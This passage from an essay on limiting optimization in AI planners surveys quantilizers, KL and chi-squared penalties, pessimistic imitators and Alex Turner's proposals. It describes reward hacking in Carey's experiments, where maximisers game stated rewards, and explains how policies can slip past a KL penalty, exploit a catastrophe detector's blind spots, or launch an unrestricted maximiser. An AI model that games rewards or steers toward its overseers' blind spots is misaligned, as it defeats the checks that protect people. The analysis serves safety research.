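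The same inequality also limits what a quantilizer can achieve, because it can make success at most $1/q$ times as likely. Suppose one ordinary plan in 20 completes a task and one in a million is a missed catastrophe. If the score identifies success well, drawing from the top twentieth makes success nearly certain and keeps the risk of a missed catastrophe to at most 1 in 50,000. But if only one ordinary plan in a million succeeds, the same quantilizer succeeds at most once in 50,000 attempts. Making success nearly certain would require a $q$ of one in a million, and the bound would then allow a catastrophe every time.

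Quantilizers are therefore useful for tasks that ordinary plans achieve far more often than they cause catastrophes. Quantilizers would be of little help to someone who wants a plan that no person would have thought of.

### Experiments with quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the stated reward differed from the intended goal. Recorded runs of people playing each task served as samples from the base distribution. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the fraction of these runs with the highest stated reward.

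- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly. The stated reward was for being far to the right. A system that maximised it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling. The stated reward was for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's own score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser did exactly that, keeping the ball there indefinitely.

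The quantilizers outperformed the maximiser on the intended goal in all three tasks, but so did plain imitation of the human players. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with $q = 0.01$. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Lack of data may explain part of this. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper runs but only about four of the 380 pinball games, which is very few for a neural network to imitate. Carey also notes that the quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution and only approximated the method, so the theoretical guarantee didn't fully apply.

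Carey also showed that, in theory, the guarantee holds only if plans can't be much better than their scores suggest, though they can be much worse. Suppose half of people's plans do 1,000 units of hidden good and half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. Plans drawn from the base distribution then do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer whose score happens to favour the harmful half does 1,000 units of harm every time. Taylor's bound still holds for the probability of a catastrophe, which can't be negative, but not for overall value.

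According to Carey, researchers working on planning with learned world models had independently arrived at the same method by 2017, using the model's predicted performance as the score. They didn't analyse in much detail why it worked, but their use of it is close to how it would be used with a catastrophe detector.

### Penalties for straying from a base policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a quantilizer. The system may choose any distribution over plans, but it loses points for moving away from a base policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the system maximises

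$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule reweights the base:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}.$$

A quantilizer gives every plan above its cut-off the same boost in probability, whereas a KL penalty gives higher-scoring plans larger boosts, with no cap. In the million-plan example, the penalty multiplies the odds of a missed catastrophe by roughly $e^{3/\lambda}$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score from about 1 to about 2.1, and the risk from about 0.2% to about 4%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a higher average score, 2.7, and a fifth of that 4% risk. The penalty does worse here because it most favours the highest-scoring plans, where the missed catastrophes are concentrated.

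Randomness is also part of the protection. Carey points out that an algorithm can have unlimited losses if it always chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to people's actions. That action could cause enormous hidden harm but be one people take too rarely for the harm to show in their average results.

### Rare plans with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely when the score has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base policy.

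The trick is to behave normally almost all the time and to choose an absurdly overrated plan once in a while. If the policy picks such a plan with probability $p$, and the plan has probability $d$ under the base policy, the KL penalty is roughly $p\ln(p/d)$. Suppose the probability of an error of size $x$ falls only as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$:

- An error of 10,000 has a base probability of about $e^{-100}$. Choosing it once in 1,000 times adds 10 to the average score and costs about 0.09 in divergence.
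- An error of 100 million has a base probability of about $e^{-10{,}000}$. Choosing it once in a million times adds 100 to the average score and costs about 0.01.

The gain grows while the divergence shrinks, so no fixed value of $\lambda$ prevents it. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of 10,000 would have a base probability of around $e^{-50{,}000{,}000}$. Choosing it once in 1,000 times would add about 50,000 to the divergence for the same gain of 10.

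Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the system as useful as one likes. They also adapted a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. But they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and may appear in future sources of reward.

A policy that does something strange once in 1,000 times is still nearly as useful on average as its base policy. But for a planner that must not fail even once, choosing the most overrated plan available once in 1,000 times is a serious problem, because that plan may well be a catastrophe the detector missed.

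### A stricter penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes two changes to the penalty. One is to compare the results of a policy's actions as well as the actions themselves. A policy can differ from the base by one slight turn of the steering wheel and still drive off the road. The penalty therefore applies to the occupancy measure $\mu$, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

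The other is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ belongs to the base policy. This charges far more for making rare things common. If we treat the overrated plan above, with a base probability of $e^{-100}$, as a single outcome, choosing it once in 1,000 times costs 0.09 in KL divergence but about $10^{37}$ in chi-squared divergence.

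With this penalty it is possible to prove that optimizing a flawed reward improves the true one. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy with divergence $\chi^2$ from the base can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

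$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

If $r = 0.8$ and a policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 1 standard deviation when $\chi^2$ is 4. When $\chi^2$ is 16, the lower bound is −0.5 standard deviations, so the true reward might fall.

In each of several environments used to study reward hacking, penalties on the occupancy measure led to a higher true reward than penalties on the choice of actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version, and often achieved a higher true reward.

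*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this framework with robust optimization, choosing what does best in the worst case. It sets the strength of the original penalty at $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation. $\lambda$ is about $0.44\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $0.87\sigma$ at 0.5, so the penalty keeps the system closer to its base policy when the designers trust the proxy less.

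Designers would have to estimate $r$, and rare catastrophes make that estimate unreliable. In the million-plan example, suppose each plan's true value equals its score, except that a missed catastrophe loses 1,000 points. Across all the passing plans, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.06. But someone who checks 5,000 of them will probably see no catastrophes and measure a correlation of 1, which makes $\lambda$ zero and removes the penalty.

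The chi-squared penalty also protects less well against catastrophes than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of 99 from its base. Other policies with the same divergence can raise the risk of a missed catastrophe from 1 in 9,001 to about 10.5%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most 1.1%. They do so by putting all the extra probability on the catastrophes, which the quantilizer prevents by capping the probability of each plan.

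### When the base policy is itself a guess

All of these methods assume that the designers have a safe base policy. In practice they usually have a neural network trained to imitate one from records of what people did. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains how a learned base policy can undermine a KL penalty. An imitator might use Bayes' rule to update several theories about a person's behaviour from records of what they did. In a situation the records don't cover, the imitator is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A planner can then take those actions without incurring a large KL penalty.

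Suppose the real person would take a dangerous action once in a trillion times, but the imitator puts the chance at 1%. A planner that always takes the action has a divergence of $\ln(10^{12}) \approx 27.6$ from the person but only $\ln(100) \approx 4.6$ from the imitator. If the action scores 10 points more than the alternatives and $\lambda$ is 1, a penalty based on the real person would stop the planner from taking it, but a penalty based on the imitator doesn't. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has the same problem, since it could choose that action every time. The search may even favour plans that lead into unfamiliar situations, because the penalty is weakest there.

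The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every theory of the person's behaviour that is plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns it. If one theory assigns zero probability to a driver swerving onto the pavement and another assigns 1%, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help.

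As long as the imitator keeps the true theory among its candidates, it never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would. A penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as strong as one for departing from the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes this as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do".

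This approach has the same limitation as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. If the theories disagree about nearly everything, little probability remains for any action, and there may be no policy that stays close to the imitator without constant help. The need for human oversight may never end, which the paper acknowledges could be a significant drawback.

The discussion on Forethought's newsletter also compares quantilizers with risk-averse AI systems, whose goals give less weight to each additional gain. Such a system has less reason to gamble for a huge payoff. But it can still be a maximiser, and when each plan's predicted outcome is certain, valuing extra points less doesn't change which plan ranks highest. In the million-plan example, a risk-averse planner would pick the same plan as before.

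### Building a planner that doesn't aim at the evaluation

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks designers shouldn't build a system that looks for whatever plan an evaluator rates most highly, because such a system is searching for inputs that fool the evaluator. He also thinks they shouldn't use a fixed rule to pick the best of all possible plans, since these include every plan that the rule gets wrong. He is about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

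He compares two ways a mother might get her child to do better at school. She could make the child want to work hard, or want plans that she would rate as hard work. At first the results look alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they involve him. The child who wants high ratings starts spending time near the gym. With a better understanding of his mother, that child may find far stranger plans that she would rate even higher. The child who wants to work hard has no reason to pursue any of these plans.

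Turner proposes building something like the child who wants to work hard. The system's values would influence which plans it thinks of and how long it thinks about them, as well as which one it chooses. In one rough sketch, an AI that values diamonds starts with a plan to do nothing. It thinks of five changes, adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. It can also think about its own thinking, so if it predicts that a line of thought would trick it into a plan that produces no diamonds, it has a reason to avoid that line of thought.

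He argues that such values needn't be perfect. Someone who cares slightly more about grades than learning and someone with the opposite preference will both probably do well at school. An evaluator doesn't have this margin for error when a strong search optimizes against it, because one badly overrated plan may be enough to spoil the result.

Turner doesn't think quantilizers solve the problem either. He asks what the base distribution and the cut-off should be, and whether any cut-off would give mostly good plans if they were drawn at random from all possible plans. Taylor's proposal doesn't use a base like that, but it's fair to ask where a good one comes from.

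### Does the pressure come back?

Critics reply that any capable system must select strongly among possible plans, however it works internally. If the selection favours something slightly different from what people want, the results will be bad. Considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that produced them may already have done most of the selecting. A system that sticks to plans similar to ones people have already tried would be safer, but eventually people will want new kinds of plans.

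They also point out that designers must first get the right values into the system. If someone training an AI mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one and rewards the AI for showing it, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. Preventing this requires a good evaluator, which Turner hoped to do without.

Even an AI with the right value may end up searching for errors in it. Suppose a diamond-making AI finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and since the cheaper process always looks attractive, its search keeps testing the limits of what counts as a diamond. One critic asks how this differs from a planner that searches for an evaluator's mistakes.

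Turner answers that making a mistake is different from looking for one. He accepts that the hard-working child could do something foolish, such as asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to improve his concentration. But the child wants a plan that actually helps, so he will drop this one if he learns that the surgery would kill him. By contrast, a system that optimizes only for a high rating has no reason to drop a plan when it learns that the rating is wrong.

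Turner's proposal is a good answer for errors that the system can recognise. An AI that doesn't want a catastrophe won't use its understanding of the detector to work out which catastrophes would pass. The proposal therefore removes the deliberate search for the detector's blind spots, which is the most efficient way to find them.

The argument is less convincing for errors that nobody has noticed. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested exploited errors in their world models without aiming to, because they kept the plans with the best predictions. Turner's sketch also keeps whichever change has the better prediction, so it can accumulate errors in the same way. Considering five changes at a time doesn't prevent this. A search that keeps each small improvement can quickly reach a blind spot that random draws would rarely hit, as with the catastrophic plan that needed 20 features to pass.

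It would help if the system habitually stuck to the kinds of plan that its world model predicts accurately. Its habits would then serve as a base distribution, with the same limits. The habits would have to be safe to begin with, and a task that requires something unprecedented would pull the system away from them.

### The incentive to loosen the limit

A limit on search works only while people keep it, and stronger search usually earns more, so people have a reason to loosen it. In the million-plan example, moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the average score from 2.7 to 3.4 and the risk from 0.8% to 5%. The operator sees the higher score at once but may not see the risk for some time. If a company loosens the limit and carries out ten plans, there is a 59% chance that none of them is a catastrophe, in which case everyone involved might reasonably conclude that the old limit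 was too strict.

Whoever sets the limit may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose each point of score is worth £1 million to a company, and a catastrophe would cost the company £10 million and everyone else £1 billion. Loosening the limit earns the company about £730,000 more per plan and adds about £430,000 to its expected losses, so it looks profitable. It also adds about £43 million to other people's expected losses. A company that kept the stricter limit would earn lower returns than a competitor that loosened it.

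When too much search visibly hurts the task, designers can have an incentive to limit it. For example, early stopping improved Tian and colleagues' planner on the Wall task. Ordinary failures are frequent enough for designers to learn where to stop, but missed catastrophes may be so rare that more search starts to do harm on average long before anyone sees one.

The planner may also find a way around the limit. An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because a suitable base distribution would make it very unlikely to hand the decision to a maximiser.

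That depends on what people ordinarily do. Engineers already hand many problems to optimization software, so a base distribution that imitates them will include plans that start an unrestricted search. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 does so, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ will start an unrestricted search every time. To remove such plans from the base distribution, designers would need a detector for plans that start a dangerous search, and the quantilizer would favour the high-scoring ones that this detector missed.
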